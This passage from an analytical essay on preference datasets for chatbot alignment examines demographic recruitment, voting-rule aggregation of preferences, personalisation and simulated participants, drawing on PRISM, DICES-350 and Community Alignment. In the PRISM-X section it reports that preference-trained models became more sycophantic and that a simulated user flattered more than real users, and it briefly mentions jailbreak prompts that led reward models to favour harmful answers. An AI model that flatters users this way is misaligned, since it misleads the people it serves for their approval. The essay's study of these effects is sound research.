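If combinations of traits matter most, researchers need enough people with each combination. Two genders, three age bands, five ethnic groups and two levels of education make 60 combinations. If the 104 participants in DICES-350 were spread evenly, there would be fewer than two per combination.

Merging groups solves this problem but can hide differences between them. For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues set a recruitment target for "Asian" participants as a single group, and they acknowledge that their categories simplify the population. Homan and colleagues found that East Asian and South Asian women differed from White participants in opposite directions, so averaging them could make it seem that neither group differed. Even the finer categories are hard to interpret, because many of the South Asian participants presumably lived in India, which makes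 it difficult to separate ethnicity from country.

"Other" is the least informative category. To protect participants' anonymity, Homan and colleagues used it to group four Middle Eastern or North African people with two who had declined to state their ethnicity and one who had chosen "Other". They estimate that this group was 2.6 times more likely than White participants not to call a conversation safe, with a 96% probability that the difference is in that direction. Even if the estimate is right for these seven people, it can't be generalized to any population.

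The same analysis includes ten Indigenous participants, a category that covers American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders and Indigenous Mexicans. Homan and colleagues report that these participants were particularly sensitive to how harmful a conversation was. Ten people are too few to establish what Indigenous people in general think, but their judgements are still valuable, and a researcher could read them one by one to look for objections that others missed.

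### Whether to recruit by demographics

One reading of this evidence is that recruiting by demographic group is still the best available way to avoid missing views. Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey. They recommend defining the target population, filling quotas for its subgroups and using several recruitment channels to reach under-represented people, steps a builder can take before knowing anyone's views.

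A demographic trait can be worth considering in recruitment even if it barely helps predict an individual's preferences. Suppose 15% of a minority group object to a certain kind of answer, compared with 2% of everyone else, and the group makes up a tenth of the population. Group membership explains only about 5% of the variation in who objects, and the best guess for any one member is still that they don't. But a sample of 100 people that includes ten members has a 3% chance of containing nobody who objects, and that chance rises to 13% if the dataset's builder leaves the group out. The builder can't know in advance which answers will be like the one about the lynching tree.

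On the other reading, builders should recruit by values or opinions, or model individuals directly. Demographic balance doesn't guarantee a balance of views. In Community Alignment's US data, matching on age, gender and ethnicity slightly widened the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning participants. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, political orientation affected the trained models about as much as ethnicity. Maurer and colleagues found that how much people cared about protecting the vulnerable had an effect on their ratings in both halves of D3CODE.

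Some of the evidence for this reading is weaker than it appears. In the largest of Maurer and colleagues' datasets, the only individual characteristics with an effect in every subset were whether participants were fine with seeing a comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Unsurprisingly, people who want a comment removed also call it toxic. A dataset builder also couldn't recruit people by their opinion of a comment they haven't read yet.

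Recruiting by general values is more practical, but no census records how many people hold them, and a dataset builder has to ask participants about their values before filling quotas. Modelling individuals requires judgements from each person, so it can't help anyone who was never recruited, and current methods work worst for people with unusual views.

The evidence is therefore a strong argument against using demographics to predict people's preferences, but a much weaker one against using them to recruit participants. Most of it comes from judgements of offensive or unsafe text, and groups may differ more or less when they choose between ordinary chatbot answers. Until researchers know, dataset builders could reasonably recruit from a broad range of demographic groups, include a few questions about values in the screening survey, and then invite more people whose answers are rare among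 those already recruited.

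## Turning many people's preferences into one model

A model trained on a perfectly representative sample can still serve only part of the population. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on people's choices between a secular reply (X) and a religious reply (Y) to the grieving user. Group A makes up 60% of participants, and 90% of them choose X, while group B makes up the other 40%, and 90% of them choose Y. Each participant compares the replies once, and the developer pools the choices.

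X wins 58% of the comparisons (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two scores is ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. Although this gap is small, a model that only maximises its score will give X every time. People in group A then get the reply they prefer 90% of the time, while people in group B get theirs only 10% of the time.

With the shares reversed, Y wins 58% of the comparisons and the model always gives Y. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to show how abrupt the switch is. If group A has 51% of the participants, everyone gets X, and if it has 49%, everyone gets Y. The outcome therefore depends on who is recruited. It also depends on how many pairs each person judges, because people who judge more pairs supply more of the reward model's training data. If each member of group B judged twice as many pairs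 as each member of group A, Y would win 56% of the comparisons, even though group A was in the majority.

In practice, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the formula for the ideal result:

new odds of X over Y = starting odds × exp(β × score gap)

A larger β here means a weaker penalty. If the model starts out giving X and Y equally often, it ends up giving X 58% of the time at β = 1 and 96% of the time at β = 10. The result also depends on the model's starting point. If the participants favour Y, the religious reply, by the same margin, but the model starts out giving Y only 4% of the time, the model ends up giving Y 51% of the time even at β = 10.

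### Letting some people choose for everyone

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM's ratings to test how much the choice of participants matters. They drew random samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the census-matched US sample and identified the language model with the highest average rating in each. They then measured how well that model suited the whole US group and various parts of it, using its average rating and how often people rated it highest in the opening turn. They did the same for the UK.

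Smaller samples were more likely to lead to the choice of a worse model. Similarly, if a developer in the two-group example asks 11 randomly chosen people, there is a 29% chance that most will choose Y, the less popular reply. With 101 people, the chance falls to about 5%.

Kirk and colleagues also let samples of 100 people from a single group choose, using only men, only White participants or only people aged 45 and over. In the US, the all-male samples chose worse for the population than mixed samples of the same size. The all-White samples seemed to choose better for the population on average, but they left non-White participants worse off.

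The example suggests how this can happen. A sample of 101 people from group A alone will practically always pick X, which suits the average person best, while a mixed sample will sometimes pick Y by chance. The all-A sample is therefore slightly better for the population as a whole, but group B loses its small chance of getting Y. A developer who is judged on average satisfaction can thus get a better result by leaving a minority out of the sample.

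No model was the US participants' first choice more than 45% of the time, even though each person compared at most four models at once. If they had compared all 21 at once, the figure could only have been lower. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. But their experiment only let people choose between finished models, and a model that adapted its answers to each user might do better than any of these.

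### Reward learning as a voting rule

With two answers, the one that wins more comparisons gets the higher score. With three or more, it is less obvious what the scores represent. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied cases where something that affects people's choices is missing from the reward model's input, such as which group a participant belongs to. They proved that standard reward learning then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the others.

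At the best fit, each answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its average observed chance. The predicted chance rises with the score, so an answer that wins more often on average must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equality back to Ernst Zermelo's work on ranking players in tournaments.

Now add a third reply, Z, which offers comfort and mentions faith as one possible source of it. Suppose the groups choose as follows:

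| Comparison | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| X over Z | 80% | 10% | 52% |
| Z over Y | 90% | 40% | 70% |

If every pair comes up equally often, the Borda counts are 59% for Z, 55% for X and 36% for Y. The reward model ranks Z first, even though a narrow majority prefers X to Z. Borda tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a slim majority loves. That seems a good result here, since group B much prefers Z to X, though critics complain that it rewards bland answers.

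A developer can easily undo it by reducing the judgements on each pair of answers to a majority vote before training. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers do this. The reward model then ranks answers by how many of these votes they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. X wins both of its votes, so the model ranks X first.

The result also depends on which answers participants see. If near-identical replies tie with each other, Z comes first only when religious replies make up more than a seventh of the candidate answers. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, only about 4% of independently sampled answers were traditional. At that rate X would win, even though no participant's preferences had changed. Social choice theorists, who study rules for collective decisions, call near-identical options clones. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble many others,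 but somebody still has to decide which answers count as similar.

The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models use the same parameters to score every answer, so changing one score affects others. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, in some constructed cases, this leads the reward model to score one answer above another that everyone prefers.

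### What pooled comparisons hide

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Suppose the information is worth 10 units to each poorer student and −1 unit to each richer student. If 80% of users are richer, mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 units per user on average, but users prefer other content in four comparisons out of five.

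Like Whitfill and Slocum, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't always identify the best option. They also warn that giving more influence to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a 2026 position paper, argues more broadly that a reward model trained on pooled data can't distinguish general agreement from an even split. This claim is too strong, because agreement produces a large gap between the two responses' scores and an even split produces none. However, the model can't distinguish an even split from general indifference.

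Having each participant judge two similar pairs helps distinguish a divided population from a nearly indifferent one. If the population consists of groups A and B, a person will make the same kind of choice both times with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. If instead everyone is nearly indifferent and picks the secular reply 58% of the time, the figure is 51%. A researcher can see the difference only if the dataset has participant codes that link each person's choices.

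*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long people take to choose. The method treats a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference, and the paper proves that this method can recover the population's average preference even if each anonymous participant makes only one choice. Response times are easy to record, but people also take longer when they read slowly or are interrupted, so the method needs testing on long chatbot answers.

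Forcing people to pick a winner can also hide that they would accept several answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or not. They give the example of Malaysia's year of independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For each of 107 prompts, three participants judged three answers. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority, so picking one winner would discard an answer that most participants had accepted.

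The figure is less informative than it looks because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and random acceptance at that rate would still have given about 80% of prompts two or more majority-approved answers. The written reasons are better evidence that people were applying different but coherent standards. The study is still a useful reminder that a losing answer isn't necessarily a bad one.

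Some preferences can't be expressed by choosing between two answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found that people often attach conditions, such as wanting a behaviour only on request or only if it suits the user's age. Pooled choices don't record those conditions.

### Choosing the rule openly

Any method that trains one model on many people's choices uses some aggregation rule, whether or not the developer has thought about it. According to *Differential Voting* (2026), the choice of training loss (the formula for the error that training reduces) determines which voting rule the reward model approximates. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose the rule deliberately. They expect this to make systems fairer, catch errors that a narrower group would miss and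 win broader acceptance.

They show how much the rule matters with an example in which 23 people rank three options, here called P, Q and R:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | P | Q | R |
| 4 | P | R | Q |
| 9 | Q | R | P |
| 4 | R | P | Q |
| 2 | R | Q | P |

Three respectable voting rules each pick a different winner from the same rankings. The traditional Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so R wins with 25 points, ahead of Q with 24 and P with 20. Instant runoff eliminates R, which has the fewest first places, and P then beats Q by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs starts from the majority votes, which form a circle in which P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P. It drops the narrowest of these victories, P's over Q, so Q wins.

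Conitzer and colleagues suggest having a jury rank the same answers to each prompt and then combining the rankings by a published rule. This requires several people per prompt, which PRISM lacks. Alternatively, a developer could train a model to predict individual ratings, simulate a group that matches the affected population, and aggregate the simulated ratings. However, current methods often fail to predict the preferences of people with unusual views well.

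Social choice theory can't identify a perfect rule for combining preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person's ranking always decides the result. Publishing a rule doesn't make it neutral either, since CoVal-core has a documented procedure and still tilts towards dominant views. If most people prefer X to Y and those are the only options, a representative jury will usually pick X under any ordinary majority rule.

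Rules also differ in how easily participants can manipulate them. Suppose one person thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. The average is 5, but the first person can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 either way. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count also gives people reasons to misreport. Paid participants probably have little motive to misreport now, but an organised group might if it knew that its answers would shape a popular chatbot.

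### Alternatives to one answer for everyone

The table applies four approaches to the original example, with X and Y as the only replies. The percentages are people's chances of getting the reply they would have chosen.

| Approach | Reply | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise one pooled reward | Always X | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| Help the worst-off group | X and Y equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% |
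| Match the split in the comparisons | X 58% of the time, Y 42% | 56% | 44% | 51% |
| Separate models, with perfect sorting | X for group A, Y for group B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to raise the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. The method doesn't require the groups to be known in advance. It starts with several reward models, assigns each participant to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its assigned participants' choices, and repeats the last two steps. This again requires participant codes.

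In the example, the method would give X and Y equally often, even if group B were only 5% of the population. Some people will see that as fair, and others will think it gives a tiny group too much influence. The method also has a technical difficulty, because Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful only as differences within a group. The developer therefore needs a further assumption to say which group is worse off.

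Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the participants. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the other group was ten times as large, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42%, worse than guessing. Language models trained with such unbalanced rewards beat the starting model in only 45–46% of comparisons judged by the smaller group's standards, while the MaxMin models won 56–60%.

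However, the MaxMin models seem to have learned from equal numbers of each group, so the fairer comparison is with single-reward models trained on equal groups, which won 52–54%. With only 50 test prompts, that difference could easily be chance. A minority most needs protection when it is sparse in the data, and *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) examines whether the method stays fair in that case.

Proportional methods avoid the abrupt switch from X to Y, since a small change in the sample only slightly changes how often each answer appears. The simplest version picks a participant at random and gives that person's favourite answer. Kim and colleagues show that pooled comparisons generally don't contain enough information to do this exactly, because different populations can produce the same totals. Their algorithm works out which populations could have produced the totals and chooses a compromise,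 with a setting that shifts it towards the majority's favourite. A developer would not want strict proportionality everywhere, because if 5% of participants preferred a dangerous answer, the model would give it 5% of the time.

### Learning a range of rewards

A reward model can also represent disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train one to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree about the answer or judge it by different standards.

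They tested the idea on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, which mixes two standards of judgement. An ordinary reward model trained on both parts scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into misbehaving. Using a distribution to score each answer by its near-worst case lowered the rate to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Such caution makes sense for safety, but it might make a chatbot too cautious on any subject that people argue about. In the grief example, it would steer the model away from both X and Y if people disagreed less about Z.

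*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a small set of reward models, trained so that the share of them scoring one answer above another matches the share of people who prefer that answer. Five equally weighted reward models, three scoring X higher and two scoring Y higher, would come close to the 58–42 split in the example. A developer could then train a language model on each reward model and show users answers from several of these language models, let users pick one, or choose one at random for each request.

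This approach doesn't need participant codes or group labels, but it does need an estimate of how people split on each pair, ideally from several judgements. Finding a perfect set of reward models is computationally hard even for a single prompt, although small approximate sets always exist. The researchers also prove that dropping extreme reward models loses little accuracy, which partly answers the worry about dangerous minority preferences. The reward models don't correspond to real groups, because many mixtures of people could have produced the same data.

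Separate models do best in the table, but only because the table assumes perfect sorting. If the system assigns 60% of each group's members to the right model, people get the reply they would have chosen 58% of the time, no more often than if everyone got X. The two groups share the benefit evenly, which may be worth having, but a developer who sorts people by weak demographic clues shouldn't expect much improvement overall. Asking users what they want is likely to work better.

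Personalisation can also reinforce people's existing views and narrow the information they see. Conitzer and colleagues add that some institutions, such as a national government, may need one system for everybody, and that separate AI systems with different goals could come into conflict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the more basic objection that some recorded choices don't reflect any stable preference, so developers should check for one before tailoring a model to it. Repeating a few questions would be an easy way to start.

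### Choosing whose feedback to collect

Few developers can afford enough judgements to learn everyone's preferences well. One option is to let an AI model predict most people's choices and spend the budget where its predictions are worst. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, estimate the value of asking a person one more question as roughly the product of three things:

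- how much error the answer would remove
- the priority that the developer has given to that person's group
- a factor that is larger for people whose preferences the data currently represent badly

The third factor can be large. Suppose the data's accuracy score (maximum 1) is 0.9 for someone in group A and 0.7 for someone in group B. At the setting used in the main experiments, a question to the person in group B counts about 2.5 times as much, even if both answers would remove the same amount of error.

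Ding and colleagues compared models trained only on AI predictions with models trained only on true answers. Replacing the predictions with true answers for a well-chosen 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap in how well the models predicted preferences. This is promising, but the people in the experiment were synthetic, and the researchers used existing labels instead of asking anyone. The method also relies on other AI models to estimate where the predictions are wrong. If all the models make the same mistakes about religious users, their predictions will agree, and the method will have little basis for selecting those comparisons for human answers.

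Collecting more feedback from a badly represented group can also backfire if the developer pools everything into one reward. Ding and colleagues avoid this by giving the model each person's profile, so it can learn that different people want different answers. Without profiles, asking group B extra questions would have the same effect as recruiting more of its members, and could switch everyone's reply from X to Y. A developer who asks some people more questions to understand them better therefore needs to give each of their answers less weight when pooling.

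## What goes wrong when one dataset stands for everyone

The people who build a preference dataset usually know whom it leaves out, but researchers who reuse it may know the dataset only from someone else's summary, which is often more favorable than the original paper.

In a May 2026 review, Ziems and colleagues misdescribe the participants in Community Alignment. They write that the dataset's 15,000 participants came from five countries through YouGov, but those people answered a separate Meta survey. The released dataset comes from 3,603 hired participants. The mistake makes the number of participants about four times too large and gives the target population as adults in general instead of AI users.

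The two groups were easy to confuse because Zhang and colleagues mention "representative samples from five countries (N=15,000)" in their abstract and, a few sentences later, a dataset with participants from five countries. They give the figure 3,603 only in the body of the paper, and they explain in a footnote why they don't call the dataset's matched subsets representative.

Zhang and colleagues report a median of 67 comparisons per participant, which is too high for a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 15,000 participants. With that median, at least 7,500 people would have made 67 or more comparisons each, for a total of over 500,000.

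Ziems and colleagues also write that PRISM recruited people from "33 underrepresented countries". PRISM's team ran 33 recruitment studies, but two of them covered the UK and the US, which supplied almost half the participants. Another covered Asia as a whole, and others covered Germany, Norway and Switzerland. Kirk and colleagues are partly to blame, because they mention the 33 studies in a paragraph about the rest of the world, and only a table in the appendix makes clear that the UK and the US are among them.

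In a third example, Ziems and colleagues state that over 13,000 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant and that 89.1% "of these annotators" identified as male. But only 270 contributors, about 2%, answered the project's demographic survey.

These errors hardly affect the review's argument, and Ziems and colleagues themselves warn that crowdwork platforms have limited global coverage. But a researcher who chose a dataset based on these descriptions would wrongly expect a nationally representative sample and data from 33 neglected countries.

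### What researchers have used PRISM for

Zhang and colleagues chose PRISM for their training experiment partly so that nobody could blame a failure on a narrow group of participants. But a GPT-4o judge made all the choices, and the participants influenced the experiment only through the prompts they had written, so the experiment isn't evidence about what they prefer.

They also call PRISM the most diverse open preference dataset then available. That may well be right, but the other datasets were not very diverse. Kirk and colleagues write that they "avoid overstating claims on diversity" and that White Western participants still dominate the sample. They also caution against treating the ratings as objective truth, because preferences depend so much on context.

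In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) used the PRISM dataset to train models and then invited the original participants back to try them. The paper has the same lead author as the original PRISM paper. Its methods section repeats that PRISM skews towards White, Western and English-speaking people, but its discussion calls the participants "a globally diverse population". The paper also mentions PLUS, a 2026 method that learns to summarise users' preferences in text, and reports that it transferred well to PRISM's data. That result shows that the method can predict the choices of English-speaking Prolific workers in 2023, but not whether it works for anyone else.

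### Population, language, period and task

A dataset can be a poor substitute for the people a developer cares about in several ways, and each has a different remedy.

A dataset may record the preferences of people unlike those who will use the model. *PRISM-X* cites research by Movva and colleagues, who found that Reddit users favoured informal answers while PRISM's participants disliked them. Training a model on one group's choices would make it worse for the other, at least in this respect, and collecting more data from the same group wouldn't help.

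Even a dataset that recruits the right people may collect their preferences in the wrong language. About 41% of PRISM's participants are not native English speakers, but nearly all of them wrote in English and judged English answers. Zhang and colleagues found that some models expressed more traditional values in Hindi than in English. An Indian participant who is happy with a model's English answers might therefore dislike its Hindi ones, and collecting more English data would not reveal this.

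A dataset may be out of date. Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM between 22 November and 22 December 2023. By the time they published it a few months later, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini had appeared, and all 21 models in the dataset are now obsolete. A low score in PRISM often reflects a fault that was common in 2023. For example, participants marked down refusals, but we can't tell from their scores how they would judge a model that refuses less often and for better reasons.

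People's general wishes may have stayed current longer than the answers they judged. *PRISM-X* showed returning participants the instructions for an ideal AI that they had written two years earlier, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, though it is easy to agree with one's own words. When offered the chance to edit their instructions, 47% did. The paper describes the edits as small, at an average of 121 changed characters, but the average instruction in PRISM was only about 260 characters long.

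Finally, the dataset may cover the wrong task. PRISM's scores come mostly from short answers about values and controversial subjects, so they are weak evidence of how people would judge a long report or a piece of code. PRISM's ranking of models shows how much the task can matter.

### PRISM's ranking of models

Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models using 6,669 opening prompts from 1,246 participants, each of whom had held equal numbers of unguided, values-guided and controversy-guided conversations. One model beat another if a participant scored its answer to the same prompt more than five points higher. The ranking then modelled a person moving repeatedly from model to model, usually from a loser to a winner. The more time this person would spend at a model, the higher it ranked.

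The five-point margin allows for imprecise use of the slider. In 44 cases, a participant received identical answers from different models, and their scores for these answers differed by 5.8 points on average. In 40 other cases, different people judged the same answer to the same prompt, and the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 35 points. For example, three people asked whether God exists and scored the answer "yes" at 71, 17 and 17. Many of the other cases were greetings, and some people give higher scores than others, but the comparison still suggests that most disagreement in PRISM is not due to imprecise use of the slider.

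The models' ranking changed with the sample. Llama-7b fell seven places in Asia, Mistral-7b rose seven in Africa, and PaLM 2 fell four in the US.

These regions refer to where participants were born. PRISM has 60 participants born in Asia, with no more than nine from any one country, and at least 42 lived elsewhere. Of the 118 born in Africa, 91 were born in South Africa. The ranking used only some of PRISM's participants, so its regional groups were probably even smaller. Even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings, so a seven-place shift in a group of 60 or fewer could easily be due to chance.

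Topics could also explain part of the regional differences, because participants chose what to ask. Kirk and colleagues found clusters of prompts about gun laws from Americans, about Scottish independence and Brexit from Britons, and about indigenous treaty rights from Australians and New Zealanders. A model that answers questions about Scottish politics poorly would do badly in Britain even if Britons wanted the same things from a chatbot as everyone else. Balancing the types of conversation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since people can still raise very different controversies.

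The effect of topic on model rankings is clearest when the same people hold different types of conversation. Zephyr-7b ranked highly in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Differences between participants can't explain this, because each participant held equal numbers of both types.

Kirk and colleagues also applied their ranking method to data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where volunteers compare the answers of two anonymous models. GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, and open models such as Zephyr-7b did significantly better. The formula was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference, but the participants, their reasons for taking part and their prompts differed. Chatbot Arena's users more often wanted help with a task such as coding. PRISM's limit on answer length may also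 have affected the results.

Style is another possible cause of the different rankings. Longer answers, numbered lists and closing questions raised scores in PRISM, while refusals and phrases such as "As an AI" lowered them. Such features together explained only 6% of the variation in scores, but they could still have affected the rankings, because a small effect repeated across a model's answers can shift its average.

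The gap between the two rankings therefore does not prove that diverse people want different models. To test that, researchers would need to show both groups the same prompts and answers, as Meta did for part of Community Alignment.

### Testing models on PRISM's participants two years later

In September 2025, 530 of PRISM's 1,500 participants returned for a second study, *PRISM-X*. *PRISM-X* reports that these participants came from 52 countries, presumably counted by birth, since the original participants lived in only 38. Returning participants earned £12 an hour, and the experiment took 52 minutes on average.

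Each participant compared four models:

- a generic model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct
- the same model after DPO training on everyone's PRISM choices pooled together
- a personalised version, trained on the same choices but with a short learned code for each participant
- a Llama model whose instructions included either the participant's demographic details alone or those details plus a summary of their preferences

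Participants didn't know which model was which, and the researchers shuffled the models' positions on the screen. In each of four rounds, participants wrote one prompt, saw an answer from every model and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. Three rounds used PRISM's conversation types. The fourth was about emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered as a separate type.

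| Model | Favourite after the first answer | Final rating out of 100, compared with the generic model | Stated weekly price, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic model | 22.0% | – | – |
| Personal details in the instructions | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on PRISM clearly helped, and the benefit extended to conversations about emotional wellbeing. This is good evidence that preference data can remain useful after two years and on a new subject. Personalisation added much less. The final ratings of the two trained models differed by only about 1.5 points, and participants ranked neither first significantly more often than the other.

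The trained models did well partly because their answers were longer. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the model with personal details in its instructions. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would pick an answer by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a significant lead over the generic one, but the pooled model's lead shrank considerably. Shorter answers also explained most of the disadvantage of putting personal details in the instructions. The researchers acknowledge that this method might do better with larger models and better-written instructions.

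The trained models were also more sycophantic (they flattered and agreed too readily) and more often behaved like a friend. Participants rewarded both traits, even when the researchers controlled for length. The increases were modest, at 0.5 and 0.6 points on a ten-point scale scored by another AI model. Still, they are a reason not to treat success on a preference dataset as proof of a better model. Flattery that people enjoy in a short conversation may be bad for them over a year, and the experiment didn't follow anyone for that long.

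Kirk and colleagues' experiment doesn't fully support their conclusions that pooling the preferences of a diverse population did not dilute the benefit for individuals, and that most of the gain came from diverse feedback in general. Everyone who tested the pooled model had also helped to train it, so the results can't show how well it would suit a person, let alone a country, missing from PRISM. The researchers also didn't train a model on the same amount of feedback from a narrow group, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the diversity of the feedback rather than its amount.

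### Simulated participants

Developers who can't afford new participants may be tempted to simulate them. In their 2024 paper *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, William Agnew and colleagues object that replacing people with models conflicts with the reasons for involving people, including representation and inclusion. *PRISM-X* is an unusually direct test of the practical side of this objection, because the researchers could compare each simulated participant with the real one.

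GPT-4o played the role of each participant, using their demographic details, their description of their values and their instructions for an ideal AI. In one version, it ranked the models after reading the real participant's four conversations. In the other, it ranked them after holding its own conversations.

| | Real participants | Simulation judging real conversations | Simulation holding its own conversations |
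|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the participant's top-ranked model | 69% | 40% | 32% |
| Ranked the model in the first position best | 24% | 34% | 45% |
| Ranked the model in the last position best | 29% | 15% | 7% |

Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time, which gives a rough upper limit for the simulations. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. A better baseline is to always name the most popular model, knowing nothing about the individual. The odds reported in *PRISM-X* imply that this would be right about a third of the time. So when GPT-4o held its own conversations, knowing a participant's values and background gave it no apparent advantage over knowing which model was most popular.

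The simulations did much better at predicting the overall result. Both versions' scores for the four models correlated almost perfectly with those from real people, although the version given real conversations swapped the top two. This was a fairly easy test because there were only four models and a clear gap between the trained models and the others. The result suggests that simulated participants can help a developer discard a bad model early, but it doesn't justify using them to find out what a particular person or minority wants.

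The simulated conversations also differed from the real ones. GPT-4o often raised familiar policy topics such as remote work and universal basic income, while real participants were more likely to ask about abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict or recent news. Real conversations varied far more from person to person than simulated ones did, especially on emotional wellbeing, where missing an unusual case matters most.

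When simulating users, GPT-4o was also much more flattering than real users, and this changed how the tested models behaved. The models tended to become more flattering the turn after a real user did, but slightly less flattering after a simulated user did. A safety test with simulated users could therefore miss flattery that escalates between models and real users.

GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and the researchers note that more sophisticated simulators exist. Better ones may well close some of these gaps, which would answer the complaint about accuracy but not Agnew and colleagues' deeper objection. A perfect simulation of a Nigerian user would still leave Nigerians out of the process, and no one could make it perfect without first asking enough Nigerians to check it.

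### When a whole field uses the same few datasets

Even a good dataset becomes less informative as more researchers tune their methods to it. Suppose 20 teams each test a new method on one benchmark, and none of the methods is a real improvement. If each has a 5% chance of looking better by luck, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one team will have a false improvement to publish. If each team must also succeed on a second, independent dataset, the chance falls to about 5%.

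The second dataset needs to be independent of the first. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) points out that benchmarks with different names can draw on the same surveys. A method that has learned the quirks of one survey may then appear to pass two separate tests.

Wu and Bodhwani's survey also shows that research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to serve people with differing values, often lacks a clear population. Of the 70 works they examined, all available by 14 October 2026, only 29 had both a stated goal for how a model should handle disagreement and a measured human population to judge it against. Some of the 29 had several goals or populations, which produced 38 combinations. Of these, 17 referred to countries or regions, 14 to subgroups such as age groups, and 7 to a population as a whole.

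The other 41 works aren't necessarily worse, since many study invented personas, online communities or values instead. The counts also depend on Wu and Bodhwani's search and their strict criteria. But a model described as "pluralistic" has not necessarily been compared with a real population. Wu and Bodhwani list PRISM as a source of people's preferences in conversations with AI, and name other datasets for estimating how common an opinion is in a country or subgroup. This division is sensible and close to what the PRISM paper recommends.

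### When an imperfect dataset is still the best choice

Every dataset leaves someone out, but PRISM is often still better than feedback from 40 contractors or an undocumented collection of clicks. Because PRISM is documented, a researcher can discover that its Asian group is tiny, remove the extra British and American participants, or check whether a result depends on one region. An undocumented dataset could have the same flaws without anyone being able to find them. A varied sample is also more likely to include someone who notices a problem the developer missed.

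The argument is strongest when a developer must choose between existing datasets, wants a model for a broad public and would otherwise use data from a narrower group. It is weaker when the developer has a specific population in mind. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's Hindi-speaking users would want a religious reply to a message about grief, but only 45% of the people in a large, diverse English dataset would. A random sample of 100 Hindi-speaking users would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for 1,500 people from the English dataset. The smaller sample would still give a much better estimate of what the Hindi-speaking users want, because its likely error is far smaller than the 25-point difference between the two groups.

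The argument fails altogether if developers treat having a diverse dataset as a reason not to collect more data. They can't learn from PRISM what people in India want from a chatbot, even though it is better than earlier datasets.

### Checks before reusing a dataset

The easiest check is to write down the target population before looking at any results. "Adults in Brazil who use chatbots in Portuguese", unlike "diverse users", is specific enough to compare with a dataset's documentation. The comparison should cover the people, language, date, type of task and candidate answers, and should use the original paper and its appendices, since a review article may describe the wrong group.

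A developer can test how far a result extends by leaving a group or country out of the training data. With Community Alignment, a developer could train one model on data from the four countries other than India and a second on the same amount of data with some Indian participants included, then test both on other Indian participants. If the first model does much worse, the developer has little reason to expect it to work in a sixth country. Equal performance would be only moderately reassuring, because the participants in all five countries knew some English and worked for the same labelling company.

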